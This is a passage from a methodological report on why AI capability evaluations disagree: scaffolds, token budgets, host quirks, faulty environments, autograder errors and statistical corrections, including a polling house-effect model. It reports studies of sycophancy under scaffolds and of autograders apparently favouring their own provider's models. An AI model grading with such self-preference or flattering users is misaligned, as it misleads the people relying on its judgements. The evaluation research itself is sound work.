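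If evaluators don't report their settings, a gap between their scores can be impossible to explain. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which, because reports often leave out the prompt and temperature.

### Scaffolds

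Scaffolds have larger effects. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, moves the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of a benchmark's set-up, especially for weaker models.

A scaffold comes with its own prompts, sampling settings and tools, so swapping one scaffold for another changes many things at once. A swap is enough to measure how far apart two evaluators' scaffolds are, but to learn why they differ, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time, such as by removing a tool or restoring an instruction.

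*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an online write-up of a preregistered study, reports results for six models run directly and in three scaffolds, on tests of behaviour such as bias and truthfulness. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, hands them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. The researcher examined 1,285 of the messages sent to those copies and found that the scaffold nearly always dropped the multiple-choice options from the question. A version that kept the options recovered 40–89% of the loss. Most of the apparent effect of delegating the work therefore came from the change in question format.

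Testing one change at a time can also miss interactions between changes. Suppose a larger token budget adds 2 points and a tool that summarises old messages adds 1, but the two together add 15 because the model needs the summaries to make use of the larger budget. An evaluator who tested each separately would discard both. Changes are worth testing together when there is reason to expect them to interact.

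### Token budgets and repeated attempts

The best evidence on how budgets affect measurements of dangerous capabilities comes from hacking tests. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a security company, each gave models far larger budgets than usual on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, many of which soon stopped making progress.

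AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for seven models on two simulated attacks, with no sign of levelling off. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. The choice between these two budgets would determine whether the model crossed a safety threshold of 20%.

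Tight token budgets lower scores most on long tasks, because those are the ones that run out of tokens. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network, and AISI found that no model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter tasks, the cap may hardly matter. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower collection, even with the standard cap of 2.5 million tokens. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps that cap so that results stay comparable.

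It is less clear how far this applies outside cyber. The Decoder reports that AISI also saw success on software tasks rise by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks. Biology evaluators would need to measure the effect on their own tasks.

Measuring budget effects takes fairly little compute, because one long run contains all the shorter ones. If a model solves a task after 12 million tokens, it would have failed under a 10 million cap and passed under a 20 million cap, so the evaluator can calculate the success rate at any lower budget from the logs. This method fails if the prompt states the budget, as Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified does, because the model may then work differently as it nears the limit.

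Repeated attempts need similar care. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, it will on average solve 65% of tasks at least once in ten independent attempts. An evaluator who reports the average success rate would publish 10%, and one who counts a task as solved after any success would publish 65%. An analyst can't convert one figure into the other from the totals alone. If the model instead solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half, the average is still 10%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts is only 45%. With the result of every attempt, an analyst can calculate either figure without running anything again. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations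 Across Domains* (2026) describes joint cyber tests in which government institutes used ten attempts per task.

### Faulty environments

The environment is the computer system in which an agent works. It can lower a score by breaking, or raise it by making the task easier than intended. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score from 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

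A faulty test environment can raise a model's score. In AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate with that access is very likely above 78%, but the runs provide little evidence about its success rate without it. AISI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If Sol had the same extra access, then the access alone was not enough to get in, but it could still have helped the stronger model by an unknown amount.

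Correcting the access and rerunning GPT-6.2 Astra with everything else unchanged would directly test whether the error mattered. A rerun should be affordable, since the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. Twelve more runs might not be enough, though. If the model then succeeded nine times out of 12, the estimated effect would be 25 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the access made no difference. If it succeeded 12 times again, the error probably didn't matter much to whether the model got in, though it might still have saved the model time.

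### Access routes

Two evaluators can get different answers from the same model because they access it in different ways. Epoch AI tested this with five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the company that hosted the model. It averaged four runs for each host, retried failed requests up to three times, and counted any that still failed as wrong answers.

Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, while others returned empty answers or cut them off below the length they advertised. One host ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high effort all produced the same score. GLM-4.6, which was then new, suffered more than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI's rule of counting errors as failures makes these gaps larger than they would be for a careful evaluator who reran the failed requests, as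 Epoch AI does for its published results. (OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, donated the credits for the experiments on its platform.)

The software interface also affects scores. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gain of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Both companies have an interest in evaluators using their preferred interface. Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in a benchmark that limited answers to five tokens. The service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request, and the grading software graded the error messages as answers. Raising the limit to 16 increased GPT-5.4's score from 0.3% to 81.4%.

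To catch such faults, NAAIMES recommends checking whether early results roughly match the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's results, on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test, to rule out errors in the set-up.

CAISI could use the check only for general abilities, because Z.ai published no cyber scores, and a set-up that works for science questions can still fail on a long hacking task. The check can also make an evaluator less independent. Someone who looks for bugs whenever a score is below the developer's, and stops when the two agree, will find the mistakes that lower scores and miss the ones that raise them. It would be better to look equally hard for mistakes when a score is surprisingly high.

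### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

So far the aim has been to measure the effect of a given change. Evaluators who want to know a model's maximum performance also have to search for changes that help. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for doing this in a way that other researchers can repeat. Take an invented experiment on whether instructions to plan ahead help a model solve hacking tasks. The protocol's main requirements would apply roughly like this:

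1. The researchers choose a baseline, such as the same model with a plain prompt and the same tools. A weak baseline would make almost any change look impressive.
2. They decide what type of analysis to run, for example a comparison of average success on the same tasks.
3. They run a small pilot and fix gross failures. If the command line doesn't work, no prompt will help.
4. They improve the set-up, working through prompting techniques and checking that the model uses its tools properly.
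5. They keep the tasks used for these improvements separate from the ones used for the final result.
6. They report the outcome in a standard format, even if the planning instructions didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

The fifth step, testing the top-scoring set-up on fresh tasks, removes the bias that comes from picking the highest score. Suppose a team tries ten equally good set-ups, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be nearly 8 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if all ten set-ups use the same tasks, since their errors are then partly correlated.

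NAAIMES, which refers readers to AISI's protocol, suggests using two to five tasks for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. This split leaves few tasks for the final result when a benchmark is small. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 challenges, so only 57 to 86 would be left for the final score, which would have a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points at a success rate of 50%. An evaluator with few tasks may do better to tune on a different but similar benchmark.

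The more creative parts of elicitation are harder to standardise. AISI treats them as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them. Two teams that follow the same checklist could therefore get different scores because one had better ideas.

### Recording effort in comparable units

A low score after two days of work is weaker evidence than the same score after two months. Readers can tell these apart only if evaluators report their effort, including at least staff time, tokens used and the number of set-ups tried. No single measure is enough, because a team can use billions of tokens on a bad prompt, and a skilled engineer can fix a scaffold in an afternoon. The number of set-ups tried also helps readers judge how much luck contributed to the best result.

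Evaluators also need a common way to count tokens. An agent re-reads its history at every step, so it takes in far more tokens than it writes. CAISI gives these re-read tokens little weight in its budgets. The table applies CAISI's weights to a hypothetical run.

| Kind of token | Number in the run | CAISI's weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
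| Input, counted once | 300,000 | 23% | 69,000 |
| All input, including re-reading | 10,000,000 | 2% | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 469,000 |

The run fits within CAISI's budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified. It uses 10.2 million tokens by a plain count, about four times AISI's standard cap if AISI counts every token equally. Someone who compared the two limits without knowing how each counts tokens would conclude that CAISI's was five times smaller. Other tests limit messages or turns, which can be of any length. Publishing the separate counts would let an analyst convert between most of these limits.

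Money could be another common unit. Irregular proposes cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. Cost per success also helps evaluators judge who could afford an attack. In AISI's experiment, an attempt with the 50 million token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which most criminals could afford. But prices change, so evaluators should report token counts as well.

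Effort doesn't guarantee that the elicitation worked. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a positive control, which means trying the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure brings out the dangerous behaviour if the model is capable of it, and q₀ the chance that it appears to do so if the model is not. The evidence from a failed attempt, measured in bits, is

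κ = |log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))|

Suppose q₀ is 5%. If the procedure works on 90% of capable models, a failure is 9.5 times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one, and provides 3.2 bits of evidence. If it works on only 30% of them, a failure is 1.4 times as likely and provides 0.4 bits. Either procedure could take a month of staff time, so the time spent doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

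### When one correction doesn't fit every model

A positive control and a single correction for each evaluator both depend on the assumption that a procedure that works on one model will work on the next. There is a good deal of evidence against this assumption.

The clearest example comes from the tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. Averaged over six models, each scaffold improved the results by about 2 points. But under the map-reduce scaffold, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11% to 30% for Llama 4. In log-odds, these are shifts of −0.7 and +1.2. A correction based on the average of these two shifts would have the wrong sign for Claude and be about a fifth of the right size for Llama. Sycophancy is a behaviour rather than an ability, so effects on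 hacking ability may well be more uniform.

Capability tests have the same problem, though. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. This cut off Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning, and fixing it raised the model's score by 86 points. When they standardised the set-up across all eight benchmarks, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The rankings would hardly have changed if each benchmark's original set-up had shifted every model's log-odds by the same amount.

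To allow for this, the equation needs another term:

log-odds = θ − δ + η + γ

Here γ is the extra effect of a particular evaluator's set-up on a particular model, and it averages zero across models. The evaluator effect η is then only an average. If the standard error of η is s, and γ varies between models with a standard deviation of τ, the uncertainty in correcting a new model's score is

√(s² + τ²)

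Suppose an analyst knows η quite precisely, with s = 0.1, but τ = 0.5. The combined uncertainty is 0.51, so a corrected score of 50% has a 95% range of roughly 27% to 73%, before counting chance variation in the test itself. Testing hundreds more models would shrink s but leave τ unchanged. To narrow this range, the analyst has to learn what makes the effect vary or get the evaluators to use more similar set-ups.

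Some of the largest effects on single models come from faults, such as a rejected request or a missing answer format. No statistical correction suits these, so the evaluator should fix the fault and rerun the test, or the analyst should exclude the result. That should lower τ considerably, and a correction can then address the remaining differences between working set-ups.

Part of the remaining variation is related to the models' age and ability. Newer models gain more from large token budgets, and hosts serve them less reliably at first, while weaker models depend more on the scaffold. If an analyst measures the effect of a 2.5 million token cap on last year's models, the correction will probably be too small for this year's models on long hacking tasks. It would be safer to measure the effect on recent models of similar ability and repeat the measurement with each new generation.

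## Measuring and correcting differences in grading

Grading happens after the model has finished, so an evaluator can have several graders score the same saved transcripts, which are the full records of what the model wrote and did. Any differences in the scores must then come from the graders.

### Scoring the same transcripts

Two evaluators can use saved transcripts to work out how much of the gap between their results comes from grading and how much from elicitation. In an invented example, evaluator A reports 48% for a model and evaluator B reports 36%, and each has also run its grader on the other's transcripts.

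| | A's grader | B's grader |
|---|---|---|
| A's transcripts | 48% | 41% |
| B's transcripts | 43% | 36% |

B's grader is 7 points stricter on both sets of transcripts, and A's transcripts score 5 points higher with either grader. Grading therefore accounts for 7 of the 12 points and elicitation for 5. If B's grader were 7 points stricter on one set but only 1 point stricter on the other, there would be no single split, and someone would have to read the answers the graders disagree on. Evaluators who can't share transcripts about dangerous biology can instead exchange autograders by sending the rubric, the prompt and the name of the underlying model.

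*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) applied the same idea to medical advice. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 conversations and collected replies from four models. Four autograders, one from each model's provider, judged whether the 200 replies handled the missing information properly, for example by asking a question. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the replies and GPT-5.5 passed 84%. For the replies GPT-5.5 wrote, the graders' pass rates ranged from 64% to 86%.

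To find out which grader is right, an evaluator needs some answers with known correct grades, which usually come from human experts.

### Correcting a pass/fail grader

A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of mistake, so two numbers describe it. The true-positive rate, h, is the share of genuinely successful answers that it passes. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of failed answers that it passes. If the true success rate is t, the grader passes a share h of the successes and a share f of the rest, so the observed rate is

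p = t × h + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (p − f) / (h − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using results from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to autograders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

If a grader with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10% reports that a model succeeded 40% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 35.3%. A stricter grader, with rates of 80% and 2%, would report about 29.5% for the same outputs, which also corrects to 35.3%.

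The size and direction of the bias depend on the true rate. The first grader reports too high a figure whenever the true rate is below 67% and too low a figure above that. The bias matters most for rare successes. If a model truly succeeds 1% of the time, this grader reports 10.9%, almost all of it false passes. In log-odds, the grader raises a true rate of 1% by 2.5 and a true rate of 35% by 0.2, so a constant evaluator effect η can't represent it. An analyst with task-by-task results can put the grader's error rates into the earlier equation instead:

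P(grader passes the answer) = f + (h − f) × logistic(θ − δ + η)

The effect η then covers elicitation, and h and f cover grading.

The evaluator has to estimate h and f from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both humans and the autograder have graded. Errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. With n autograded answers, and a separate calibration set of m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the standard error is approximately

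√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² h(1 − h)/m₁) / (h − f)

In the example, with 400 autograded answers and a calibration set of 100 successes and 100 failures, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of about 28% to 43%. The raw score's standard error is 2.4 points, but that doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. Autograding more answers can't reduce the corrected score's standard error below 2.5 points unless humans also grade more answers.

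It may be better not to use the autograder. If experts graded a random 200 of the model's answers and the evaluator reported their pass rate, the standard error would be 3.4 points, slightly better than the 3.8 with the autograder. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. They assumed unlimited autograded answers, but none of the seven autograders they tried was accurate enough to improve on using the human grades alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

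Some graders give marks on a scale instead of a pass or fail. The simplest correction fits a straight line, human mark = α + β × grader's mark, to 50 to 100 answers that have both marks. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) tests this on a grader whose marks were 0.71 too high on average on a five-point scale. Fitting the line to 100 answers was enough to reduce the error to within 0.08. However, the grader was synthetic, and the test used GPT-4's marks in place of human ones.

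### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by h − f, so it becomes unstable when a grader passes failures almost as often as successes. The table shows four graders scoring the same outputs, with a true rate of 35.3% and the same sample sizes as before.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Observed rate | Standard error after correction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 40% | 3.8 |
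| 80% | 2% | 30% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 40% | 51% | 14 |
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 44 |

The strict grader in the second row misses a fifth of the successes, yet its corrected result is as precise as the first grader's. An evaluator can correct for a grader's strictness, but not for its inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

The formula can also give a negative rate when the observed rate is below the estimated false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an autograder to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets such results to zero. For a dangerous capability, a corrected rate of zero means only that there are too few successes to distinguish from the grader's mistakes, so an evaluator should report the upper end of the interval along with the zero.

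If a grader passes nothing, the correction has no passes to adjust. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the grader flagged no defects, although it was known to miss about four in five kinds of defect. If a grader has an independent 20% chance of catching each real success, it will miss all ten in a set of ten about 11% of the time.

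The most misleading failures happen when the grader's error rates differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had autograders mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key supplies the true grades. By that key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 in biology. One autograder's raw marks put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. This happened because h − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

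A different correction, called prediction-powered inference, copes better with weak graders. It starts from the human grades and uses the autograder only to adjust for the luck of which answers the humans happened to grade:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (autograder's pass rate on all answers − its pass rate on the sample)

Suppose humans pass 33% of a sample, and the autograder passes 37% of the sample and 40% of all answers. With the weight λ at 0.8, the estimate is 33 + 0.8 × (40 − 37), or 35.4%. If the autograder is uninformative, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the human pass rate. In Fiedler's biology test, this method put Gemma ahead by 15 points, but the interval still excluded the true gap.

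Prediction-powered inference needs human grades for each new model. Lee and colleagues show that it also gives wrong estimates if the human-graded sample has a different success rate from the full set of answers. The misclassification formula doesn't have that problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the success rate in the calibration set and found that the formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. An evaluator could therefore calibrate a grader on a weak model's answers and reuse the error rates for a stronger model, but only after checking that they haven't changed.

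An autograder's results should still be corrected when it agrees closely with humans. The first grader in the table agrees with the true grade on 92% of answers, but the rate calculated from its marks is almost 5 points too high. Using simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw autograder marks produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical marks, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

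### Estimating severity and preferences together

Error rates describe how often a grader is wrong, but not what sways it. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from AISI, propose estimating the models' performance and the graders' habits in one statistical model. They treat each mark as a reading of a hidden continuous score, with cut-off points that divide it into marks from 1 to 10. They add terms to this score one at a time. Put together, the main ones are

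hidden score = average + model + grader + (grader × model) + slope × length

The model term measures how good a model's answers are, and the grader term measures how severe or lenient a grader is. The grader × model term measures any extra credit a particular grader gives a particular model, so a positive value for a grader and its own model suggests self-preference. The slope measures how strongly a grader favors longer answers. Longer answers may really be better, so it is useful to compare the autograder's slope with a human's.

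In the paper's example, a fictional researcher compares two models using her own marks and those of autograders. She finds that one model is better, that the autograders are stricter than she is, and that they may favour their own models. The graders agree poorly, but agreement rises substantially when she removes each grader's average severity from the predicted marks. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in severity, which she can correct. With more graders, partial pooling can make the estimates more stable for those who have marked few answers.

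All of the examples use simulated data, so they show how to look for these habits but not how large the habits are in real autograders. The method also assumes that severity shifts the hidden score by a constant amount. This seems reasonable if graders differ mainly on borderline answers, but less so if an autograder sometimes passes confident nonsense, in which case the error-rate correction fits better.

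Afrasyab's medical study applied a similar analysis to real replies. It estimated a term for each model, a term for each grader's leniency, and a term for cases where the model and grader came from the same provider. The same-provider term was +0.35 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.56. That would raise a pass rate of 70% to about 77%.

GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three graders passed 70% of them on average. Part of this 16-point gap came from GPT-5.5's leniency towards every model rather than self-preference, and allowing for that leniency reduced the gap to 11 points. GPT-5.5 ranked second among the four models when it was the only grader, but third when all four graders were used.

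The evidence for self-preference is fairly weak. The study used only 50 prompts per model, and its single author added this analysis after seeing the first results. A separate test compared the real pairing of graders and models with all 24 possible pairings and gave a p-value of 0.04, the lowest it could produce. Because the study included only one model per provider, it can't distinguish whether graders favor their own provider's models or a familiar style. For the GPT-5.5 grader alone, the interval included zero.

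Still, developers who grade their own models with their own autograders should check for the effect. Excluding each model's own provider from the grading only partly solves the problem, because each model is then marked by a different set of graders, whose severity differs. Using the same graders for every model and estimating the severity and same-provider terms is better.

### Human grades as an imperfect reference

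Human graders also differ in how strict they are. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One passed 52% and the other 70%, and they agreed on 74% of the replies. Grok 4.3 passed 66% of the same replies, so it was 14 points too lenient by the first clinician's standard and, if anything, slightly too strict by the second's. The direction of the correction therefore depends on which clinician's grades are used as the reference.

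Training doesn't necessarily remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their ratings. Even so, the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses) was between 0.09 and 0.30 on every scale, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

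Much of the disagreement was systematic. On whether a response made the AI's limits clear, one psychiatrist's marks averaged 3.8 and another's 2.1. The stricter one gave 92% of the responses a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, while the other was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their marks gives a number that matches neither standard, and using more psychiatrists would only give a more precise estimate of the mixture of standards.

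Experts may agree more on whether a laboratory protocol would work, because that is a more factual question. They could still differ on how much a vague answer would help a novice.

A corrected score is therefore an estimate of the score a particular group of humans would have given. If two evaluators calibrate their autograders against different experts, differences between the experts become part of the evaluator effect. When neither the human nor the autograder is a perfect reference, evaluators can sometimes estimate the error rates of both. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* estimated the error rates of two COVID-19 tests in this way, using three groups of patients. Each group supplies three independent proportions, nine in all, and there are only seven unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of infected people in each group.

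An analyst could treat a human and an autograder as the two tests, and three AI models as the groups. But this requires each grader's error rates to be the same for every model, and Fiedler's results show that they may not be. The simplest form of the method also requires the graders to make their mistakes independently. Two autograders would probably be a bad pair, because they may make the same mistakes. On the 31 replies that all four of Afrasyab's autograders passed, the stricter clinician failed about a quarter.

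### Building a calibration set

Experts first need to set the standard by marking a small pilot batch, discussing the answers on which they differ, and adding their decisions to the rubric, such as whether an answer with one missing step counts as a success. A clear rubric also helps the autograder. RAND, a research institute, found that giving an autograder a single rubric reduced its errors further than more complicated methods did, and sometimes made it as accurate as non-expert humans. The pilot answers should stay out of the calibration set, just as tasks used for tuning stay out of a final score.

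The calibration answers should come from real runs of every model being compared, so that the evaluator can estimate h − f for each model, as Fiedler recommends. At least two experts should mark each answer independently, without seeing the model's name or the autograder's verdict. The evaluator should keep each expert's marks even if the experts later agree on a joint grade, because the spread between experts is part of the uncertainty.

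The estimated error rates depend on how the evaluator picks the answers for experts to check. In the earlier example, the autograder passes 160 of 400 answers. If experts check 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures, and the evaluator calculates the error rates from those 200 without weighting them, the false-positive rate will look like 14% instead of 10%, and the corrected score will be 31% instead of 35%. To avoid this, the evaluator should count each checked pass as 1.6 answers and each checked failure as 2.4, so that the sample matches the full set. When the autograder passes very few answers, experts can check all of them, which leaves only the missed successes to estimate from a sample.

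Very small calibration sets are risky. Arawjo's software won't apply a correction with fewer than 15 human grades, but even 15 known failures would be too few to measure a false-positive rate. A grader that wrongly passes 10% of failures has a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 15 of them. A hundred known failures and a hundred known passes is a more sensible starting point, as long as the autograder is reasonably accurate.

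Once the calibration set exists, any evaluator can run its own autograder on it without paying for new human grades. Evaluators can then compare their graders against the same standard, which would help in joint tests, where graders have also disagreed. The set needs fresh answers as models change, because error rates measured on last year's answers may not hold for a model that writes longer or more persuasive ones. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark in which humans rate a small percentage of responses to check the automated graders. Dangerous-capability evaluators could do the same with each new model and add the graded responses to the set.

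## Estimating an evaluator's systematic difference from models tested by several

Experiments on prompts, budgets and graders require access to an evaluator's set-up. An analyst with only the published scores can still estimate the net effect of the set-up by comparing the scores that several evaluators gave the same models. The political scientist Simon Jackman solved a similar problem for opinion polls in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005).

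### Jackman's model of the polls

Jackman used 66 polls, totalling more than 72,000 interviews, that five organisations published between mid-June 2004 and the Australian election on 9 October. Their estimates of support for the governing Coalition against its main rival, Labor, ranged from 42% to 54%. That range is wider than the range of actual results in the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between the polling firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the estimates.

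In Jackman's model, each poll result y scatters around a centre μ, with a standard error s that depends on the number of interviews:

y ~ Normal(μ, s²)

The centre is the Coalition's true support on the day of the poll, α, plus the firm's house effect, δ:

μ = α(day) + δ(firm)

True support equals the previous day's support plus a small random change, whose typical size is ω:

α(day) ~ Normal(α(day before), ω²)

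This last equation connects polls from different days. Suppose one firm finds 46% on Monday and another finds 52% on Wednesday. Support has probably not moved six points in two days, so most of the gap must come from sampling error or the firms' methods.

The polls alone can't settle the overall level. If every day's support were 3 points higher and every house effect 3 points lower, the model would predict exactly the same polls. Jackman therefore fixed support on election day at the actual result, 52.74%, and estimated these house effects:

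| Firm | Interviews | House effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |
| Roy Morgan | Face to face, except the last poll | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 |
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 |

The average house effect was −2.8 points. Before the election, Jackman had assumed that the firms were right on average. That assumption would still have put Morgan about five points below Galaxy, but it would have underestimated the Coalition's support by nearly three points.

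### Translating the model to AI

Most parts of the model have a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| In Jackman's model | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Poll result | One evaluator's score for one model on a set of tasks |
| Number of interviews | Number of tasks and attempts |
| House effect, δ | Evaluator effect, η |
| The Coalition's support on a given day | A model's capability, θ |
| Small changes in support from day to day | No counterpart, as each model has its own capability |
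| Election result | No counterpart |

The lack of a day-to-day link makes AI data harder to use. Any two firms that poll in the same week are measuring the same electorate, whereas two AI evaluators can be compared directly only if they test the same model on the same tasks. When they do, the model's capability and the tasks' difficulty cancel out of the gap between their scores. In log-odds, the gap between evaluators A and B is

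gap = (η for A − η for B) + (γ for A − γ for B) + chance

γ is again the extra effect of a set-up on a particular model. It averages zero across models, so the average gap over many models that both evaluators tested estimates the difference between the two evaluator effects.

Jackman also assumed that each house effect stayed constant, and contacted all five firms to confirm that their procedures hadn't changed during the campaign. Analysts should ask AI evaluators whether their procedures have changed, because evaluators often change their scaffolds and budgets as models improve.

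### Eight comparisons on science questions

Epoch AI has published a small set of paired results for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared its own score with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score ± standard error | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | +1.2 |
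| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 ± 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 ± 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 ± 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 ± 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 ± 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 ± 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 ± 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each gap separately, using only that gap's standard error. None was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.32. Epoch AI took this as a sign that developers rarely overestimate their scores systematically. But with a standard error of 2.7 points, a single comparison can detect only gaps of more than about 5 points.

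Combining the comparisons gives a more sensitive test. Mistral's score is weak evidence about developers' own testing, because Mistral had not published one and Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral endorsed. The other seven gaps average +1.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the standard error of their average is 1.0/√7, or 0.38. With only seven values, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors either side of the average, from about 0.2 to 2.1 points. The developers' scores therefore seem to run slightly higher than Epoch AI's. Including Mistral lowers the average to +0.7 and widens the interval to between −0.7 and 2.0, which includes zero.

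The seven gaps vary less than Epoch AI's standard errors suggest. Their standard deviation is 1.0 points. If the standard errors reflected how much the gaps vary, it would be about 2.7, and a value as low as 1.0 would occur only about once in a hundred times. The gaps are probably so similar because everyone used the same 198 questions. Epoch AI's standard errors appear to include variation from which questions are in the benchmark, but a favorable set of questions raises both scores and leaves the gap unchanged.

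In an invented example of how much this pairing can help, two evaluators each ask a model 200 questions, and it gets about 75% right with both. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 4.3 points if they use different questions, but 2.2 points if they use the same questions and the model's results differ between evaluators on only 10% of them. Repeating the test and averaging the runs would lower the standard error further.

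Epoch AI may have looked for faults in its set-up whenever its score differed from the developer's, which would explain some of the agreement and make it less reassuring.

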